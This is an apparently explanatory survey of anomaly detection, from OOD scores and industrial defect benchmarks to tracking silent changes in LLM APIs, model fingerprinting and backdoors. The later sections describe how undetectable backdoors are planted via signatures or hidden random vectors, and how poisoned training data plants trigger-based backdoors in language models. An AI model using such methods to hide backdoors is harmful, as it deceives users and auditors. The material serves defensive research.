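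An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish changes that preserve the right label from changes that introduce a new class. A classifier of cats and dogs can still label a cartoon of a dog correctly, but any label it gives an aeroplane is wrong. A detector should therefore flag the aeroplane and, ideally, accept the cartoon.

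### Scoring how unusual an input is

The simplest score is the highest class probability. A classifier converts its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_i),

and the detector flags an input when the largest p_c is too low. This needs no extra training and almost no extra computation.

The energy score also uses the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_i).

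The detector flags inputs with high energy, which means a low log-sum-exp, log Σ exp(z_i), where the z_i are the logits. Suppose a network with three classes gives one image the logits 5, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1. The highest softmax probability is 148.4/152.1, or 0.976, and the log-sum-exp is 5.0. A second image gets the logits 10, 6 and 5. Each logit is 5 higher, so each exponential is 148.4 times as large, and the probabilities stay the same.

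| Logits | Highest softmax probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 5.0 |
| 10, 6, 5 | 0.976 | 10.0 |

If the second image shows an ordinary cat and the first shows something that only faintly resembles one, only the energy score, not the softmax score, can separate them. But familiar images aren't guaranteed to get larger logits, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the loss.

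Other scores use the network's activations, such as the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, which some attack detectors also use. This distance treats each class as a single cluster around its average, but a class can form several clusters. For example, one activation might be near −3 for black cats and near +3 for white cats, with an average of 0. An input with an activation of 0 then gets a distance of zero and looks normal, although no cat in the training data has an activation near 0.

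The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this assumption. It is

D_k(x) = ‖a − a_(k)‖₂,

where a is the input's list of activations and a_(k) is the kth closest list in the training data. For the input at 0, the nearest cats are about 3 away, so the detector can flag it. In exchange, the system has to store the training activations and search them for every new input.

One-class methods need no class labels, only a collection of normal inputs. In the neural version of support vector data description, a network φ learns to place normal inputs close to a fixed point c by minimising the average of

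‖φ(x) − c‖²,

and the same squared distance then serves as the score for a new input. A network that sends every input to c would reach a perfect loss of zero and detect nothing, so the designer has to rule that solution out.

### How well simple scores do

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods on the same data. It divided the new classes into near ones, which resemble the training data, and far ones, which don't. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near images came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones showed digits, textures and scenery. The table gives the AUROC in percent, so guessing would score 50.

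| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and adjusts the rest before computing the energy. It ranked first on ImageNet among the methods that need no retraining but did much worse than the plain softmax score on CIFAR-10, and no method was best on every benchmark.

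The gap between near and far classes on ImageNet comes partly from how the test was designed. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues could not easily sort new images by meaning. Instead, they sorted them by how hard they were to detect. On CIFAR-10, where they sorted by content, the softmax score did only 2.7 points better on far classes than on near ones. On CIFAR-100, it did slightly worse on far classes, 77.8% compared with 80.3%.

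On near classes, complex scores rarely helped much. On CIFAR-10, the softmax score beat 15 of the 19 other methods that need no retraining, and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet it beat 18 of 19. On the full ImageNet it beat 12 of 18, and the other six led it by at most 2.2 points. On far classes, however, 14 of the 18 methods beat the softmax score on ImageNet, and ASH beat it by 10.5 points. A more complex score is therefore worth trying mainly when a developer expects irrelevant images rather than, for example, unfamiliar species of bird.

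These results come from tests that treated only new classes as abnormal and did not include changes such as blur. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes and counted them as normal, the softmax score's AUROC on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near classes and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far ones. Most other detectors lost more than 10 points on near classes. Such a detector would often reject a blurry photograph that the classifier could have labelled correctly.

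### Objections to the scores

Li and colleagues argue that scores taken from a classifier measure the wrong thing, so better formulas will not solve the problem. The softmax score measures how strongly the classifier favours one known class over the others. A blurred picture that could be a cat or a dog gets a low score even though the picture is normal, and an aeroplane can get a high score for "dog" if it happens to share the features that separate dogs from cats. Distances between activations measure how unfamiliar an input's activations are, but training does not require a network to represent differences that don't help separate its own classes.

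Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Cats and dogs produced overlapping activations, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. They also tested ImageNet networks by training a linear classifier on the activations of both normal and foreign images, although a real detector could not be trained this way. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder foreign images. Li and colleagues treat its errors as a limit for every method based on activations, but a nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better.

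Some of the remaining error came from irrelevant activations. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of foreign images made detection worse on others, so a developer would need to know in advance what the foreign images look like.

One reply to this objection is that a detector can use a network with broader training. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, did better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier in every comparison they made. Li and colleagues answer that larger models and more data still don't remove the mismatch. The objection also matters less if the developer wants to catch the classifier's mistakes, because a picture that could be a cat or a dog may need checking even though it isn't foreign.

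Another approach works without a classifier. It uses a generative model to estimate how probable each image is and flags improbable images as unusual. This can fail badly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics more than the content of the pictures.

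A simplified case shows how a foreign image can get a higher likelihood than any normal one. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values independently follows a normal distribution centred on mid-grey. The most likely image is then plain grey. Its probability density is about e^1,536, or 10^667, times that of a typical training image, but no training image looks like it, because thousands of values would have to equal their average at once. A detector that flagged unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones would catch the grey image. The 2018 paper objects only to relying on the likelihood alone, and accepts that generative models can detect foreign inputs with other measures or modified training.

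Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs reliably. Part of the reason is that if the same image can come from either the normal source or a foreign one, no rule can classify it correctly in both cases. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even when the two sources never produce the same input. It also finds that detection becomes learnable in several of the unlearnable settings under a weaker standard, which allows the amount of data needed to differ from case to case.

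Fang points out that the conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice, and gives other conditions under which detection is learnable. For example, suppose every foreign input is more than a distance r from every normal one, and the training data is dense enough that every normal input is within r of a training example. A nearest-neighbour detector with threshold r would then make no mistakes. Photographs of the world in general vary too much for a developer to collect them this densely. Factory inspection is a more promising use, because photographs of one product under one lamp vary much less.

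### Comparing patches with a memory

A factory produces thousands of good parts, but nobody can list every way a part might fail. Defect-detection researchers therefore normally train models only on images without defects. The detector must also locate the defect so that engineers can check the decision and trace the cause.

Small defects are hard to detect because they change little of the image. Suppose a detector divides an image into 784 patches and gives each normal patch a score of 1. A scratch raises the score of one patch to 5. The image's average score rises only from 1 to 1.005, which normal variation between parts could easily hide, but its highest score rises from 1 to 5.

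PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced, relies on this highest score. It works as follows:

1. Run each normal image through a network already trained on ImageNet. Take the activations from two middle layers at each position, and average them with those of neighbouring positions. Each resulting list of numbers describes one patch.
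2. Store the lists from all normal images in a memory.
3. Shrink the memory by choosing patches one at a time, always adding the one farthest from those already chosen.
4. For a new image, find the distance from each patch to the most similar patch in the memory. These distances form a map of likely defects, and the largest one gives the score for the whole image.

Before a final adjustment for rare normal patches, the score is

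s(x) = max_p min_m ‖p − m‖₂,

where p runs over the patches of the new image and m over those in the memory.

The detector uses the middle layers because the last layers mostly describe which ImageNet object a picture shows, which is little use for finding a scratch on a bottle. The memory soon becomes large. With a similar detector, *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) obtained 133,376 patches from 521 images. If a developer shrank this memory by keeping a random 1% of the patches, a printed mark that appears in only a few of them might be lost, and the detector would then flag the mark on every good part. Choosing the farthest patch each time tends to keep such rare but normal details.

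### From near-perfect scores to 57%

MVTec AD is a collection of 5,354 images of 15 products and materials, with every defect marked. PatchCore reached an image-level AUROC of up to 99.6% on it. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) point out in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that later methods had so little room to improve that their scores often differed by less than a percentage point. They therefore released a harder collection of more than 8,000 images in eight scenarios, including transparent objects, overlapping objects and extremely small defects.

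They used AU-PRO to measure how well a detector locates defects. It averages the share of each defect's area that the detector covers, over a range of thresholds, so a small scratch counts as much as a large dent. Every method they tested averaged less than 60%. AU-PRO depends heavily on the highest false-positive rate it includes. On MVTec AD 2, *CDGP* (2026) reports 84.4% for one detector when the range extends to a false-positive rate of 30%, and 48.7% when it stops at 5%. That detector learned from some images of defective parts and used a custom split of the data, so its figures are not comparable with the official ones.

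The official contests on MVTec AD 2 use a stricter measure, the F1 score for individual pixels:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to a real defect, and recall is the share of defective pixels that the detector flags. Unlike AUROC, F1 requires a fixed threshold, so a low F1 can come from a poor map, a poor threshold or both.

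*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCore scored 3.7% in the 2025 contest and the winning entry, ISVL, scored 53.8%. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) appears to have the highest published scores from 2026. Its detector also compares patches with a memory, but it uses DINOv3, a much larger and more recent network, and processes high-resolution images section by section. The table shows F1 scores in percent, first under the lighting used in training and then under a mixture of familiar and new lighting.

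| Product | PatchCore | ISVL | SuperADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 11.5 / 9.8 | 85.0 / 81.8 | 88.5 / 86.1 |
| Rice | 3.8 / 4.2 | 66.3 / 66.9 | 73.8 / 74.3 |
| Vial | 2.3 / 2.2 | 44.0 / 42.1 | 64.4 / 63.5 |
| Sheet metal | 1.8 / 1.1 | 69.7 / 69.7 | 55.7 / 55.5 |
| Wall plugs | 0.0 / 0.0 | 12.0 / 6.2 | 26.4 / 18.4 |
| Can | 0.3 / 0.1 | 17.0 / 9.2 | 11.6 / 0.4 |
| Mean of all eight | 3.7 / 3.4 | 53.8 / 51.4 | 57.4 / 54.4 |

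SuperADD's scores on individual products vary widely around the mean. It does well on fabric but almost always fails on cans, whose defects a person can barely see. It finds tiny defects in rice and walnuts but often misses thin scratches on metal and a single hair in fruit jelly. It also has trouble when something is missing, as in an empty vial, probably because each patch of the image resembles a normal patch of glass or background, so comparing single patches doesn't reveal the defect.

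### What image-level scores hide

Harder images explain only part of the drop from an image-level AUROC of 99.6% to a pixel-level F1 of 3.7%, because the two metrics measure different things. The image-level AUROC ignores location. If every defective part has a large dent and a fine crack, a detector that finds all the dents and none of the cracks can score 100%. A detector can also get credit for a scratched part by mistaking a reflection elsewhere in the image for a defect.

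Image-level AUROC can stay high even when the detector cannot distinguish some defective parts from normal ones. Suppose 95 of 100 defective parts have large defects and score above every normal part, while the other five have only fine cracks and score no differently from normal parts. The AUROC is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

Computing AUROC over pixels doesn't solve the problem, because normal pixels vastly outnumber defective ones. Suppose defects cover 0.01% of the pixels, and a detector flags all of them along with 1% of normal pixels. Its pixel AUROC is at least 99%, but it flags about 100 normal pixels for each defective one, so its precision is about 1% and its F1 score is about 2%.

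Results from the 2025 contest show the gap between image-level and pixel-level scores. *RoBiS* (2025), which describes the second-place entry, reports an F1 score of 79.6% for whole images and 51.0% for pixels. Under mixed lighting, the image-level score rose to 79.9%, while the pixel-level score fell to 46.5%. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that, for the method on which SuperADD builds, image-level F1 rose from 70.2% to 74.4% under mixed lighting, while pixel-level F1 fell from 47.2% to 42.5%. A manufacturer who looked only at whole-image scores would have missed the drop in pixel-level performance.

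### Setting a threshold

A developer with no examples of defects has to set the threshold from normal images. These must not be the images in the memory, because a stored patch is at distance zero from itself. Roming and colleagues hold back one eighth of the training images, compute their maps, and multiply the 95th percentile of the scores by a constant between 1.3 and 1.5. This worked better than using the 99th percentile directly, perhaps because a few odd patches have more influence on extreme percentiles.

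The method does not suit every product. On the public test images of cans, SuperADD had an area under the curve of 51.6% when counting only false-positive rates up to 5%. Guessing would give 2.5%, so the scores contained information about the defects, but the F1 score at the chosen threshold was 0.00%. SuperAD originally set a separate threshold for each product using test images with known defects, which a factory could not do before it had seen any defects.

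A threshold based on pixels also doesn't control how many good parts the system rejects. If 0.1% of normal pixels exceed the threshold, a million-pixel image of a perfect part contains about 1,000 such pixels. To control rejections, the developer can apply Yun and colleagues' threshold rule to the highest score in each held-out image. Fifty images can then support a false-positive rate of about 2%. Where defects are rare, most alarms may still be false, as they are with rare attacks.

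The rule works only while new parts and photographs resemble the held-out ones. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes the emphasis in MVTec AD 2 on how hard it is to maintain thresholds when factory conditions change.

### Noticing drift

Conditions in a factory change gradually, and Heckler-Kram and colleagues give the examples of ageing lamps, stray light, and shifts in the camera's angle or focus. In their comparison, new lighting reduced the pixel-level F1 of two older methods, EfficientAD and MSFlow, by 48% and 59% respectively. The best 2025 entry lost only 4%. Many entries altered their training images to imitate different conditions. SuperADD, which lost about 5%, multiplies the brightness of its training images by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Such training prepares a detector only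 for the kinds of change its developer thought to imitate.

The number of alarms gives an early sign of drift. A line that inspects 10,000 good parts a day at a false-positive rate of 1% should produce about 100 false alarms, and chance alone would rarely change that by more than 20 or 30. A day with 150 alarms therefore means that something has changed, but the count doesn't show whether it was the parts or the camera. Photographing the same good part at the start of every shift helps to tell which. If that part's score rises, the lighting or the camera has probably changed.

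Drift can also reduce the number of alarms. A lens that slowly loses focus blurs fine scratches until they look like normal metal, and the falling alarm count may look like better production. Operators can catch this by regularly sending a few parts with known small defects past the camera and checking that the detector still locates the defects correctly. When conditions have changed permanently, the developer needs new normal images to update the memory and the threshold. Someone has to inspect those images first, because the detector will treat any defect that enters the memory as normal.

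## Detecting hidden behaviour and small changes in the model itself

The tests described so far assume that the model in use is the one the tester examined. But many companies use language models run by another company, which can change them without telling anyone. It might retrain a model, switch to different hardware or store the weights less precisely to save money. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from 2025. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse and went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. The chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions on three occasions.

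A tester can detect small changes in a model by comparing it with an earlier version. Detecting a backdoor that was present from the start requires other methods.

### Why tied tokens reveal small changes

A language model gives every possible next token a logit. It divides each logit by the temperature T, which the user can often set, and converts the results into probabilities p with the softmax function. It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the token with the largest logit.

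A border input is a prompt for which the two or more most likely next tokens are tied or nearly tied. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, and a small change to the model raises one logit by 0.01 relative to the other. The table shows how this changes the 50:50 split between them and how many samples a tester needs to detect the change 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Temperature | New split | Samples needed |
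|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% to 49.75% | about 310,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% to 47.5% | about 3,100 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% to 26.9% | about 35 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% to 0.005% | 6 |

At a temperature of 0.001, the tester only has to check whether all the samples are the same. An unchanged model would give the same token six times in a row 3.1% of the time and ten times in a row 0.2% of the time. Ten samples are therefore enough, and would still catch the change more than 99.9% of the time.

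Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a small change to the weights in direction h, the best possible test depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR² = (1/T²) · hᵀJᵀΣ(p)Jh,

where J contains the rates at which the logits change with the weights, and Σ(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ. The part after 1/T² is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If two evenly tied tokens move apart by δ, this variance is δ²/4. A shift of 0.01 at a temperature of 1 gives an SNR² of 0.000025. The number of samples needed is about 7.85/SNR², or 314,000, which matches the first row of the table.

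The phase-transition theorem describes how the squared signal-to-noise ratio (SNR²) behaves as the temperature approaches zero. If a single token has the largest logit, SNR² falls to zero and small changes become undetectable. If two or more tokens tie for the largest logit, SNR² grows without limit for almost every direction of change. The exceptions are changes that move all the tied logits by the same amount.

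In the first case, suppose the top token's logit exceeds the next token's by 1. At a temperature of 0.001, the second token has a probability of about e^−1000, and narrowing the gap to 0.99 makes no visible difference to the output. A tester who sends ordinary prompts at a low temperature could miss a change that a border input would reveal at once.

Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties between logits, which they attribute to rounding and to small variations between runs of the same model. Ties would almost never occur if logits could take any value, but many models use a 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, so two different logits can easily round to the same value. Rounding this coarse could also hide a shift of 0.01, so the table describes an idealised model.

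### Finding border inputs and watching them

The method, called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), needs only the first token of each answer:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature. Keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Sample each of these border inputs 50 times to record its normal split.
3. Sample the border inputs again later, and compare the results with the record.

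The search sends each prompt three times, so it misses the 25% of evenly tied prompts that return the same token every time. Sending each prompt four times would miss fewer, but it would reduce the total number of queries only if more than 75% of the prompts were border inputs.

The simplest comparison raises an alarm when a token appears in one set of samples but not in the other. With two evenly tied tokens and three new samples, that comparison would give a false alarm about 25% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues instead took three samples from each of five border inputs and averaged the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies. If a 50:50 split collapses to a single token, the distance is 0.5. On an unchanged model, all five inputs would appear to collapse by chance in about one check in 1,000.

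B3IT was tested on TinyChange, a benchmark that alters open models by controlled amounts. TinyChange trains the models further on 1 to 4,096 examples, removes some of their weights or adds random noise to them. On nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices.

Among methods that use only the model's answers, B3IT's closest rival was Model Equality Testing (MET), which compares the distributions of longer answers. MET's AUROC was 0.61 at about the same cost as B3IT, and 0.88 at $67 a year, about 30 times the cost. B3IT's AUROC was still 0.87 when the model had undergone only a single step of further training.

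Hourly monitoring means 8,760 checks a year, so a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms. A tester can reduce the number of false alarms by repeating a suspicious check or waiting to see whether the change persists.

### Border inputs on live services

Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Each endpoint is one provider's version of one model. All of them cost no more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the results may not apply to the most expensive models.

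Testing 1,000 single-token prompts per endpoint revealed at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints, and testing 2,000 raised this to 76%. Including models that had to produce some reasoning before answering raised the share to 78%. The method could not work on two endpoints because the provider hid the reasoning, including the first token.

Border inputs are largely specific to a model, so a tester has to run a new search for each model. If a prompt was a border input on one provider's copy of a model, the odds that it was also one on another provider's copy were 2.4 times as high as for other prompts. Between different models, the ratio was only 1.07.

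The monitoring experiment used a separate, earlier list of 93 endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 53 of them and checked these once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. At these endpoints' prices, hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint.

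A public record confirms one of the eight changes. The provider Together AI announced that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two other changes, to copies of DeepSeek-V3 at other providers, may have a similar explanation. The remaining five are unconfirmed, and nobody knows how many changes the method missed.

### Tracking log-probabilities

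Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These shift slightly whenever the logits do, so the tester doesn't need a tie. But they also vary between identical requests, partly because a server processes several users' requests together, and which requests it combines affects the rounding.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with this variation by comparing averages. They send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token of output each time and average each token's log-probability. The test statistic is

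S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|,

where a_i and b_i are token i's averages before and after, and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens move from averages of −0.70, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.72, −1.17 and −3.04, S is 0.03. To decide whether this is unusual, the tester compares it with the values from random splits of the pooled samples, as in the batch tests for altered images.

The table gives the results on an earlier version of TinyChange, with 290 altered versions of five models. Costs are for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

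| Method | AUROC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is clearer than the difference in overall accuracy. Log-probability tracking was much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one in 1,024 weights, while one in 16 had to be removed for the algebra questions to detect the change reliably, and half for MET. Log-probability tracking also detected a single step of ordinary further training.

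All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a common way to adapt a model by training small added matrices. On one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step did.

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only if S exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and was above 1. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of these changes affected models with public weights. Such endpoints can change even though anyone can download a fixed copy of the model, because the provider controls which copy it runs.

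None of the providers contacted confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably superficial, because the tokens' names changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

Tracking log-probabilities is cheaper when they are available, but only 23% of responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. B3IT works on many of the others. Neither method shows what caused a change, and both can miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the fuller tests of accuracy and robustness.

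### Fingerprints that survive a change

A model's owner may instead want to recognise a stolen copy even after someone has modified it. Points near the decision boundary can serve as a fingerprint, because separately trained models have boundaries in different places. A point too close to the boundary may change class after a slight modification, while unrelated models may give the same answer for a point too far from it.

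Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, calculate how far beyond the boundary the point should lie. They take an image that the model classifies with a large margin, use the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest change δ that alters the answer, and multiply that change by a factor τ. The factor must satisfy

1 + 2e / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖).

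Here e is the largest shift in any logit that a thief's modifications might cause, and c is the steepness of the margin at the boundary. On the right, m is the smallest margin that unrelated models give the original image, and L is the highest rate at which their logits change.

Suppose ‖δ‖ is 0.5, c is 4, e is 0.5, m is 6 and L is 3. Then τ must lie between 1.5 and 2, so the fingerprint should be between 0.75 and 1 away from the original image. If modifications could shift the logits by 1.2, the lower limit would rise to 2.2, so no factor would work and the owner would have to discard the image.

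Nobody can measure e, m and L over every possible model. Yang and colleagues estimate them from a limited collection of models and ignore the most extreme values, so the limits hold only approximately. They report that their fingerprints identified copies more reliably than earlier methods based on adversarial examples did.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Change detection can reveal a backdoor added after the first measurement, because adding one usually alters the weights. But a customer may receive a model that already contains one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The company could secretly make the classifier approve any application after a tiny edit, such as a change to the last digits of the requested amount, and then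 sell these edits to applicants.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The model treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. If a signature has 256 bits and each message has only one valid signature, a random input would activate the backdoor with a probability of about 1 in 10^77.

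Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Seeing examples of activated inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the backdoor's signature-checking code is not hidden, so an auditor who inspects the network might notice it.

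Their second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor with all the weights and training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)) ).

An honest trainer draws each vector g_i from a normal distribution, keeps it fixed and fits only the weights w_i. The attacker draws the vectors from a distribution that looks normal but hides a secret vector k, for which every g_i·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the weighted cosines were 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, their sum would go from 0.7 to about −0.7 and the answer would flip.

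To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to tell the two distributions apart. This is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption on them. A similar construction for neural networks with one layer of ReLUs assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group in a random network of connections.

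In both of these white-box constructions, the attacker uses the customer's data and the agreed training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who wants proof that the training ran correctly therefore also needs proof that the random numbers were genuine.

The white-box result has a narrow scope, because in most modern networks all layers are trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that. The backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract the original from the changed version to get k, then use k on any other input.

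The result also limits what verifiers can achieve. Suppose a training method produced networks with no adversarial examples. An attacker who backdoored that method could produce networks that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest ones, although every input has an adversarial example nearby. A sound verifier would never certify a backdoored network as robust. If it were efficient and regularly certified the honest networks, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Any efficient, sound verifier must therefore fail to certify some robust networks.

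### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training by a customer can fail to remove a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but has zero gradients with respect to its weights, which means gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

Another option is randomised smoothing, with noise much larger than the edit that activates the backdoor. The customer does not need to know how the backdoor was designed, but must know roughly how large the edit can be. Cancelling a large edit may take so much noise that the model becomes useless on ordinary inputs.

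*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses known properties of the correct answers. It draws on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random questions.

A backdoored model might compute f(x) = 3x correctly for every input except x = 7, with all arithmetic modulo 101, so that numbers start again from 0 after 100. To find the correct value of f(7), the user picks a random number r, asks for f(7 + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second result from the first. If r is 50, the model returns 70 and 49, which gives the correct answer, 21. The model returns its false answer only if one of the two inputs is 7, which has a chance of 2 in 101. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error much less likely.

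This method needs no access to the weights, and it works even if no test could detect the backdoor, because the attacker controls the model but not the rule that the correct answers follow. But the user has to know something about that rule. For many tasks, such as recognising cats in photographs, nobody knows an exact relation of this kind.

### Looking for unusual computation

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an answer that a model reached through unusual internal computation, even if the input looks ordinary. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, proposed it in 2022. The idea is to explain how the model produces its answers on a trusted set of inputs, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new answer.

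Suppose a bank establishes that its classifier approves loans based on the applicant's income and debts. The model then approves an application with ordinary figures that should lead to a refusal. Income and debts don't explain the approval, so the detector raises an alarm. A detector of unusual inputs could miss this case, because only the few digits that activate the backdoor are unusual. Conversely, an applicant with an exceptionally high income is unusual, but the model may approve the loan for the normal reason.

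A large network's computation is difficult to explain in this way. Simpler detectors measure how far a network's activations on an input are from those on trusted inputs, for instance with the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has tested detectors for mechanistic anomalies, with mixed results.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the theoretical limits of detecting backdoors as they activate. In their version of the problem, the attacker must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender, given the model, must decide whether an input is the trigger.

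A defender can detect a backdoor if they can learn the model's normal behaviour from examples. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender runs the model on 10,000 random inputs and trains a new model on the answers. There is a 99% chance that none of those inputs are affected, in which case the new model learns only the normal behaviour. If it is right on 99% of random inputs, it will probably give the normal answer on the trigger, because the trigger was chosen at random. The two models then disagree on the trigger, which exposes the backdoor, but about 1% of ordinary inputs also cause a false alarm.

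Christiano and colleagues found that, without limits on computing time, defending against backdoors is exactly as hard as learning. With realistic limits, defence is strictly easier, so a defender can sometimes succeed where no efficient learner could. But defence becomes impossible for types of function rich enough to allow obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can extract its inner logic. No efficient detector can therefore catch every backdoor. This result assumes that the attacker can choose the function directly, and ordinary training does not obviously produce such functions.

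### Recovering a trigger from examples

Attackers often have much less control and may only be able to poison the training data, for example by adding prompts that contain a trigger, paired with harmful answers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such attackers cannot use a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn.

The proof treats planting a backdoor as a form of learning. Training takes examples with and without the trigger and produces a model that gives the harmful answer only when the trigger is present, so the model's answer shows whether an input contains the trigger. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker, from the same source, can run the same training and get an equally good test. If the rule for recognising triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model cannot learn it either.

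Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first two tests, each prompt was a list of 16 numbers. One test used an easy rule, under which the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The other used a hard rule, under which it depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, modulo 1,024. The other three tests used published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice. After training that included 10,000 triggers, the attacker's and the defender's models had to separate new triggers from other prompts. The table shows their accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

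| Trigger rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Word choice (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's model still separated its own training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy. It had memorised many of them without learning the rule, so the backdoor did not work on new prompts.

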